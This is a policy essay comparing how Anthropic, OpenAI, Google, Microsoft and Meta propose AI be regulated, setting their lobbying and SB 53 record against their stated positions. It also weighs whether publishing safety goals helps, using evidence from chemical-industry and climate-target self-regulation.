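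In its summary of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says governments should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. The full framework offers several ways to do this without choosing one. In one version, a government agency could act only by going to court.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic published the framework eight days after OpenAI's proposal of June 3. That puts publication on June 11, before the July 1 deadline for policy proposals in Anthropic's Roadmap, although Anthropic's log entry of July 8 made the framework look a week late. Meeting the deadline raises Anthropic's strict score from three out of seven to four.

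OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on recent state laws, with more power for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, called the company's approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until Congress adopts a national standard. By September, he was urging Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

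OpenAI's plan calls for preemption, meaning federal law would override state law, which would relieve the company of state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI had worked out preemption far more fully than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who should assess models.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggests a regulator funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Before a major release, companies would declare to the regulator that they had followed their own safety frameworks, and auditors would check this once a year. The auditors would see a standard set of documents and report confidentially after the company had a chance to respond. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as "voluntary" when he announced the plan (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic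 approach to AI governance*).

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis went further in July, proposing a standards body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that frontier models would have to pass the body's assessment. The body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks (Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026)). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, as Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*.

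*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the main policy statements of five companies. For Microsoft, it had to rely largely on a 2023 document in which the company wanted a regulator to license powerful models and the data centers that train them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects review before release and says the United States could lose its lead if releases are delayed "even by a month". He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. His essay doesn't mention outside audits, although he promised an outside audit when he signed the White House accord in September.

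| Company | Could someone stop a release? | Outside audits | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, by one of several routes | Evaluators publish their reviews, and an agency might assign them at random | Keep them unless Congress passes rules at least as strict as Anthropic's proposals |
| OpenAI | Not addressed | Required | A bridge to a national standard |
| Google | Companies certify themselves, though Hassabis would require models to pass an assessment | Annual and confidential, at first only of procedures | The federal government should lead on national security |
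| Microsoft | Yes, by refusing a license | Part of licensing | Criticizes the current patchwork |
| Meta | No | Not mentioned | Wanted federal law to override them in 2025 |

The companies broadly agree that Washington should be more involved, but Pielemeier and colleagues found that their most important disagreement is over whether to slow or stop frontier development. The Future of Life Institute noted in its AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of a pause, provided that their rivals stopped too. None had settled what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

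### How to compare positions with conduct

An observer can check a general position against five kinds of evidence, each with gaps.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying disclosures | Total spending each quarter and the subjects discussed | Which side the company took, the cost of lobbying on any one bill, and lobbying of state governments |
| Letters and testimony on a named bill | A position that people can quote back to the company | Private conversations, and bills on which it stays silent |
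| Donations to political committees | Which candidates and causes the money helps | Whether an executive's own donation reflects company policy |
| Trade associations | Opposition that members may not want to voice themselves | Which members asked for it, and whether any disagreed |
| Amendments | What legislators weakened or strengthened | Often, who asked for the change |

Lobbying totals are the easiest figures to find, but they may also be the easiest to misread because they combine spending on many issues. *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Meta was still the biggest spender among the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech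 lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Meta also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and energy, so its total doesn't measure its opposition to AI rules.

Anthropic's lobbying total doesn't measure its support for them either. The company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but only some of its lobbying was about AI safety standards. It also lobbied on military purchasing and export controls. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which led the company to take models offline, and any business in that position would have had reason to hire lobbyists.

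### One bill from start to finish

SB 53 has a longer record than the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee in July 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI lobbied Newsom to veto it, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial*. Anthropic first criticized the bill, then helped change it and concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. xAI's Elon Musk supported the bill.

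The new bill concentrated on disclosure, and legislators weakened it further "to address opposition concerns". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from September 11, 2025, lists the changes. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public reports. The analysis doesn't identify who asked for each change.

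Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the date of the amended text, but said it would prefer federal rules. Amodei told KQED that the narrowed bill balanced safety and progress (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). The endorsement was useful because the bill could still have failed, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have backed the version with audits.

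Most of the opposition came from trade groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three others, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless amended. The committee warned that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest changes to the bill. *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (Bloomberg Government, August 2025) reported that Google belonged to Chamber of Progress and that OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing to fight state AI rules in general.

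| Company | General position in 2026 | SB 53 before it passed | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 | Political money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strict federal rules, with state laws until then | Endorsed it after the amendments | Nearly $2 million | $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation |
| OpenAI | Mandatory federal rules, with matching state laws until then | No public stance, but urged Newsom to align California with federal and global rules | $1.2 million | None given directly to super PACs, by its own account, but its president co-founded one |
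| Google | An industry-funded regulator | No stance of its own recorded, but trade groups it belongs to objected | $3.57 million | None listed in the Index |
| Meta | Cooperation with the government, but no review before release | No public stance, but a trade group it belongs to objected | $5.99 million | None listed in the Index |

xAI took no public stance on the bill. The last column covers only what the Future of Life Institute recorded, so Google and Meta may have made donations that it doesn't list.

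Federal lobbying totals reveal little about the fight over SB 53 in California. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying and Google $3.6 million in the quarter when the bill passed. Both figures are close to those for spring 2026, when the bill was already law.

Companies spoke more favorably of SB 53 after it passed. A letter from the California congresswoman Matsui (2025) quotes favorable statements by OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI was "pleased" that the state had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". In September 2026, Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", although the Index records no public stance. Both can be true if OpenAI began supporting the bill after the vote, when its support could no longer help the bill pass.

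Google writes in its 2026 white paper that it has supported state laws requiring safety frameworks. It doesn't name the laws there, so readers can't easily compare this support with its trade groups' objections to SB 53.

The same companies now favor the audits that California dropped. OpenAI calls independent audits one of three essential parts of a state law and endorsed an Illinois bill that requires them. Google proposes a weaker kind. The companies may have changed their minds as models improved, which is the reason Lehane gives for OpenAI's late support of some other California bills. Companies that now want audits could still ask California to add them to its law.

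### Leaders' warnings and their companies' positions

The Future of Life Institute found that the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing and external audits, while OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

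Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future has raised over $125 million to fight "burdensome regulation", including mandatory safety tests before release. In September 2026, Brockman signed the White House accord, which promised independent assessments. The super PAC's opposition to mandatory tests conflicts with OpenAI's stated support for mandatory checks, though it is consistent with supporting the accord's voluntary ones.

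Google DeepMind's Hassabis has said AI could be "terribly destructive", while Google opposed SB 1047 and strict treatment of general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. A trade group that includes Google also opposed the Illinois bill. This gap may be partly because Hassabis runs a subsidiary and the parent company has its own policy staff. That structure makes it less likely that his warnings are insincere, but it also makes them a poor guide to what Google will lobby for.

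The case against xAI is weaker on legislation. Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", and the Index mostly records no public stance by xAI on AI bills. But Musk's support for SB 1047 fits his warnings, and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code. The Index has stronger evidence about xAI's conduct, since it found no sign of a meaningful safety team.

The Index's evidence on all three companies predates Hassabis's proposal and OpenAI's latest endorsements. One of its reviewers also runs Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53. She may not have graded this subject, but the panel wasn't entirely neutral about the bill.

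### Objecting to a badly drafted bill

The companies' best reply is that someone can favor regulation and still oppose a bad bill, as people with no products to protect sometimes do. For example, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes the proposed Great American AI Act as the best federal framework yet, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws.

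Tech Policy Press considers a similar defense of OpenAI, that it opposed SB 1047 mainly because it thought states were the wrong level of government to regulate frontier AI. This is plausible, since OpenAI's 2026 proposals include audits and incident reports much like those in SB 1047. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI lobbied against strict rules in Brussels, or why, in 2025, Altman opposed federal approval of models. OpenAI has objected at the state, federal and EU levels, so it probably objects to the rules themselves.

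Sincere critics of a bill can also publish the wording they want before the vote, then support the bill if they get it. Anthropic came close to doing this with SB 1047. However, a company could use the same method to remove everything that would cost it money, so an observer has to check what the amendments did, such as whether they clarified a vague definition or deleted the audits.

Timing is another clue. OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in September 2026, after the legislature had passed them but before Newsom had decided whether to sign. The endorsements came late but could still influence his decision.

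House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in their 2025 tax bill. The ban was a top priority for Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Bad drafting in state laws is a weaker defense here, because the ban would have stopped good and bad laws alike while there were no federal rules to replace them. A company that mainly wanted better rules would have asked for the federal ones first.

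The FRONTIER Act is now a good test of whether companies' lobbying matches their stated positions, because it combines outside checks and mandatory safety frameworks with the single national standard that several companies have requested. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer that violated an emergency order to restrict a dangerous model could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to address catastrophic risks. ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* objects to that clause and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

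Lehane called an earlier draft of the bill "a productive step forward" but didn't endorse it. A trade group for major technology firms praised a draft in June (Insurance Journal, 2026). Companies' calls for regulation will look sincere if they support the final bill with its penalties and outside checks intact. If they lobby to keep the limits on states and weaken the rest, it will be reasonable to conclude that they mainly wanted relief from state laws.

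### Money in favor of regulation

Donors can benefit from supporting regulation as well as from opposing it. Leading the Future's backers would benefit if lawmakers rejected mandatory tests and liability. Anthropic gave its $20 million to Public First Action, which plans to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. The company could benefit if they win. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the company argued that the bill would stop rivals from gaining an edge by dropping their safeguards. Anthropic already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so it would have to change little to comply.

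Some parts of Anthropic's framework would also help its business. The company wants official channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which competitors train their models on another model's answers. It also wants a rule barring agencies from disadvantaging a developer for reasons unrelated to how dangerous its models are. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic also has a business interest in it because the Pentagon recently blacklisted the company.

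Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, says some large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to get rules that lock out smaller competitors. Anthropic's proposal gives his claim only limited support, because it would exempt companies below its revenue and spending thresholds. It would also expose Anthropic to fines and let the government block its models, so self-interest explains only part of what Anthropic wants.

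The size of the donation is weak evidence that Anthropic cares about safety. At its second-quarter rate, the company takes in $20 million about every four hours, so it could easily afford the same gift even if it had no interest in safety. It would be better evidence if Public First Action backed candidates whose proposals would hurt Anthropic, for example by making it delay a profitable model.

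## Whether companies should publish their priorities

A company that published nothing could not miss its own deadlines or contradict its own policy positions. OpenAI would have faced no questions about 20% of its computing power if it had never mentioned the number. The usual argument for publishing anyway has three premises:

1. A published priority gives outsiders something to check.
2. Companies behave better when outsiders check them.
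3. Rivals and legislators copy what a company publishes.

If all three are true, publishing does good. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, describes similar hopes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wanted the frameworks to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out rules that governments could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks.

### Whether outsiders get something to check

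Outsiders could check whether Google kept to its 2018 list of forbidden uses, at least in clear cases. They could check very little of OpenAI's compute pledge, because nobody outside the company knew its total compute. Many safety frameworks are also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, found that most use conditional wording for their critical commitments and leave the final decision to executives. That may be sensible when the science is uncertain, but it leaves outsiders less to verify.

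Outsiders also need to know when a company changes its wording. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of safety frameworks and compared each change with the company's own explanation. Companies clearly disclosed 36% of the important changes, vaguely disclosed 34%, and left out the other 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In nine cases, a company changed a document but kept the same web address or version label, so two people could have different texts under the same name.

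These figures depend on many judgments about wording. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results. Companies also vary widely in how they document changes. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, while xAI explained none of the four revisions in the sample. So a published framework gives outsiders something to check, but they often have to compare the versions line by line to do it.

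### The chemical industry's promises

The chemical industry offers a test of whether promises change conduct. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, public opinion turned against the whole industry. In October 1989 its American trade association created the Responsible Care program. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to have programs for reducing pollution but set no targets for the reductions. Each company assessed itself once a year and reported to the association. The association required no outside check and had expelled no member for falling short.

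In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the program's members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that the law required factories to report. The data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies, 130 to 160 of which belonged to the program. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

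Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. In one statistical model, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. In another, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, membership had no significant effect, but this model could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the program did harm, but they found no evidence that it helped members improve faster.

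The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Its improvement sped up after Responsible Care began, though members improved no faster than before. One possible explanation is that the program drew public attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrasted the program with the nuclear power industry, whose own safety institute twice showed its assessments to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The chemical industry later moved some way in this direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that it replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security program with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites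 a federal report that credits the study with helping to improve the program.

Responsible Care is more like the White House pledges than Anthropic's Roadmap. Companies adopted a shared list of practices, assessed themselves and faced little risk of punishment. The study is therefore good evidence that promises alone may change little, but weaker evidence about goals whose results the public can see. The study would also be hard to repeat for AI, because frontier developers don't have to report their safety failures in a common unit like pounds of toxic emissions.

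### Emissions targets that disappeared

Corporate climate targets are closer to dated safety goals. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with targets for 2020. They used data from CDP, which collects companies' climate disclosures, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

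| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

A target counted as having disappeared if the company hadn't met it and stopped reporting on it before the final results were due. Finnair, for example, announced in 2017 that it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% by 2020. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements for 2020 did not mention that target and gave new ones for 2025 and 2045.

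Of the companies that reported an outcome, 88% succeeded (633 succeeded and 88 failed), but this excludes 320 companies whose targets disappeared. Among companies whose disappeared targets were for total emissions, 63% would have missed them. If the same was true of all 320, about 200 more companies fell short, more than twice the number that reported a failure. Other companies may have dropped a target because they had set a more ambitious one.

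Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Yet companies had received better media sentiment and ratings when they first announced their targets. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and usually face no detectable penalty for missing it.

The press covered only three failures, all of which the companies had already admitted in sustainability reports. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz, two of the three companies, did about 4% and 6% worse than expected around the time of the articles, and both companies received shareholder proposals about the environment the following year. Two companies are weak evidence, but Jiang and colleagues reasonably worry that the public may punish honest companies more than those that hide their failures.

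The data came from the companies themselves, and the pandemic may have affected some outcomes. The main analysis also had no comparison group of companies without targets, so it can't show whether setting a target reduced emissions.

AI companies probably can't drop a goal as quietly as other companies have dropped climate targets, because there are few AI companies and journalists watch them closely. Among companies with climate targets, those that received more press coverage on greenhouse gases met more of their targets and let fewer disappear. But journalists still need something to report, and if OpenAI has published no figure for its compute pledge by the end of July 2027, that pledge will have disappeared in much the same way.

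### Evidence from inside an AI company

Anthropic's experience with its misuse filters is the most direct evidence that publishing can change an AI company's conduct. Karnofsky believes the filters would have been weaker without something like Anthropic's published policy. After Anthropic published a report on these safeguards, employees who wanted to change them often heard that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

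Karnofsky helped design this approach, so he has a stake in its success. But he also writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he is unsure whether this particular goal deserved so much effort, which makes his account more believable. His account also fits the evidence from other industries. Anthropic's staff expected somebody to ask about the safeguards, while most companies that missed their climate targets had little reason to expect questions.

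### What rivals and legislators copy

By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Williams and Freund write that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's example wasn't the only reason companies published frameworks, since many had promised in Seoul to do so.

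Karnofsky thinks legislators worry about slowing the industry down and so find it much easier to require what companies already do. He concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. California, for instance, made large developers publish a framework but let them decide how strict it should be.

Companies can also copy weaknesses. METR's original proposal for such frameworks included a clause that would let a company continue if less careful rivals raced ahead, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted versions of it. No company has copied Anthropic's Roadmap. In the climate study, companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, perhaps because they had noticed that missing a target had no consequences. Targets remain popular; *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies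 disclosed a climate target in 2025.

The argument for publishing therefore holds only if what others copy is worth copying. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they cost about the same and there is strong evidence that they work better. This could help, because it gives a rival that wants to raise standards a reason to publish how well its safeguards work.

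### Safety-washing

The most common objection to publishing is that it makes safety-washing easy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI companies define what safety means, judge whether they meet their own standards and interpret the results. King and Lenox describe a further danger, which they call a "smoke screen". If good and bad companies all adopt the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart.

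The best reply is that people can use even an insincere statement against the company that made it. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack quotes OpenAI's assurances about oversight. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* also connects such commitments to how courts judge negligence. A company that says nothing is no safer and may be harder to hold responsible.

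This reply works only for specific statements. For vague ones, journalists and rating organizations could give companies less credit for announcements and more for results.

### Delayed regulation

Voluntary promises may also persuade people that they don't need a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on voters, activists and government officials. They asked people whether they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described voluntary measures and asked again. Depending on the version, the companies would use 30% or 70% recycled material, and half or all of the industry would take part.

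Malhotra (2019) summarized simulations based on the results. Supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry adopted weak measures, and 4% when it adopted strong ones. Weak measures therefore gave the industry about four fifths of the political benefit of strong ones. This should worry anyone who values the White House pledges, because most leading American developers signed them and they required little.

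Later experiments point the other way. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes one that found no effect of voluntary efforts on support for regulation. Several governments have passed AI laws that borrowed from frameworks companies had already published. Publishing is therefore unlikely to have prevented regulation altogether, but it may have led to weaker laws. A delay would also matter more if companies abandon their promises in the meantime. Axios concluded in July that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

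### Outdated plans and distorted judgments

A promise can commit a company to the wrong work. Anthropic's policy emphasized preventing the theft of model weights, so the company worked hard to limit how quickly data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks this was a fairly good bet but worries that it led Anthropic to neglect many small, routine security improvements. He also fears that employees who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording and ignore its purpose. The pause promise also showed that a company has a reason not to admit a danger if doing so would hurt it badly.

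His remedy is for the company to publish ambitious but achievable goals that it can change. He compares this to running a race, where he expects to go faster if he tries to beat his personal record than if he tries to beat the world record. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. The critic thought Anthropic should have described the old policy as an internal document shared for transparency, without promising to follow it in future.

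These positions are compatible. Flexible goals do little harm if a company labels them as flexible, as Anthropic now does in its Roadmap. A company can meet achievable goals and still be far from safe, but readers can compare Anthropic's goals with its separate recommendations for the industry.

### Security details and commercial plans

A detailed security goal can show a thief which defenses are missing, and a dated research goal can show a rival what the company plans and when. Anthropic redacts its Roadmap for both reasons. A company can publish the result it wants and keep the method private, but readers then have to trust the company about what it removed.

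An outside reviewer can assess a company's redactions. Williams and Freund describe such a procedure for Anthropic's Risk Reports. If a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted", an independent party will assess whether the redactions materially change its conclusions. The protection is weaker because Anthropic decides whether the redactions are significant. The company could easily extend the same review to its Roadmap.

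Commercial secrecy is a less convincing excuse for publishing no goals at all. OpenAI announced target dates for an automated research intern and an automated researcher well in advance, although both plans were useful to competitors. Companies evidently disclose plans when they want the publicity, so outsiders should be suspicious if companies claim to need secrecy only for unflattering plans.

### Control of the research and policy agenda

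A large company that publishes its priorities can influence what others study. Strauss and colleagues found that other researchers cited the safety and reliability work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than that of any of the six universities in the study. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. Money adds to this influence, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) warns that the industry's incentives can affect which questions seem worth pursuing and which answers lead to grants and tenure.

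Research can mislead the public even when no one falsifies anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the example of tobacco companies that promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but the research drew attention away from cigarettes. A similar pattern may exist in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in 49% of the work it examined. The ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and sparse in research on how the platforms themselves work.

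Oliver Habryka similarly complains that the AI safety field put most of its resources into testing models for dangerous abilities and persuading companies to make commitments based on the tests, when it should have urged governments to slow AI development directly. One estimate in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion put the share at about 60% of the field's talent and money. Others thought this was too high because many researchers had kept working on understanding and preventing misalignment.

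The best reply is that a company with this much money and data will influence research whether or not it publishes its priorities. If it publishes them, critics can at least see what is missing. The universities also devoted only 6% of their papers to the high-stakes subjects, barely more than the companies, so corporate priorities can't fully explain the gap. But criticism doesn't fund alternative research. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to data on how people use AI systems, which would let them pursue questions the companies hadn't chosen.

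### Four policies compared

A company can stay silent, publish only focus areas, publish dated goals with a public log of changes and results, or accept commitments that an auditor or court can check.

| Policy | Safety-washing | Delayed regulation | Outdated plans | Secrets | Control of the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Avoids it | Mostly avoids it | Avoids them | Protects them | Influence continues out of sight |
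| Focus areas only | Serious risk, since a company can hardly fail | Some risk | Little risk | Little risk | Serious risk, but critics can see the list |
| Dated goals with a public log | Smaller risk if people read the log | Some risk | Small risk, since goals can change | Some risk, even with redactions | The company still chooses the goals |
| Audited or binding commitments | Smallest risk, if the terms are specific | Small risk if a law sets the terms, larger if audits are voluntary | Serious risk | An auditor can check them privately | Depends on who writes the standards |

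No one prominent appears to have argued in print that companies should keep their priorities private. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* comes closest, remarking that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes. That is true, but outsiders can't tell which silent companies have them. California law also requires large developers to publish something.

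Karnofsky comes closest to defending vaguer statements. He now thinks that policies many people find "frustratingly vague" can have a huge impact in the right context. Vagueness suits research, where nobody knows in advance which questions will prove useful, but it suits safeguards much less, because outsiders need to know whether they are in place.

Karnofsky supports dated goals, as do Williams and Freund, who also want firmer promises on matters such as staffing. The evidence on revisions and climate targets suggests that the log should list every change, because Zhu found that companies left fewer changes unannounced when their explanations listed more separate items. It also suggests that the log should give a final result for every goal, including those the company has replaced. Anthropic's log largely does both.

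The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues against leaving this to the companies, which write the standards and grade themselves. King and Lenox would add outside penalties. Zhu wants laws to require companies to list each change, because existing laws in California and the EU don't.

A disclosure law can also backfire. Jiang and colleagues found that companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met fewer of their targets, mainly because more of the targets disappeared. One explanation they offer is that companies under pressure lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. A law on AI goals should therefore require a final report on every dated goal, including any the company has dropped. Jiang and colleagues also suggest fixed dates for announcing results, like those for earnings reports.

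A company could publish focus areas for open research questions, dated goals for safeguards it is still building, and binding commitments for the few protections it already has and expects to keep. A binding commitment would suit Anthropic's protections meant to keep its models from helping with biological weapons. The company has had these protections since May 2025 and already promises to maintain them, so a legal duty would add a penalty for breaking that promise without committing the company to an untested plan.
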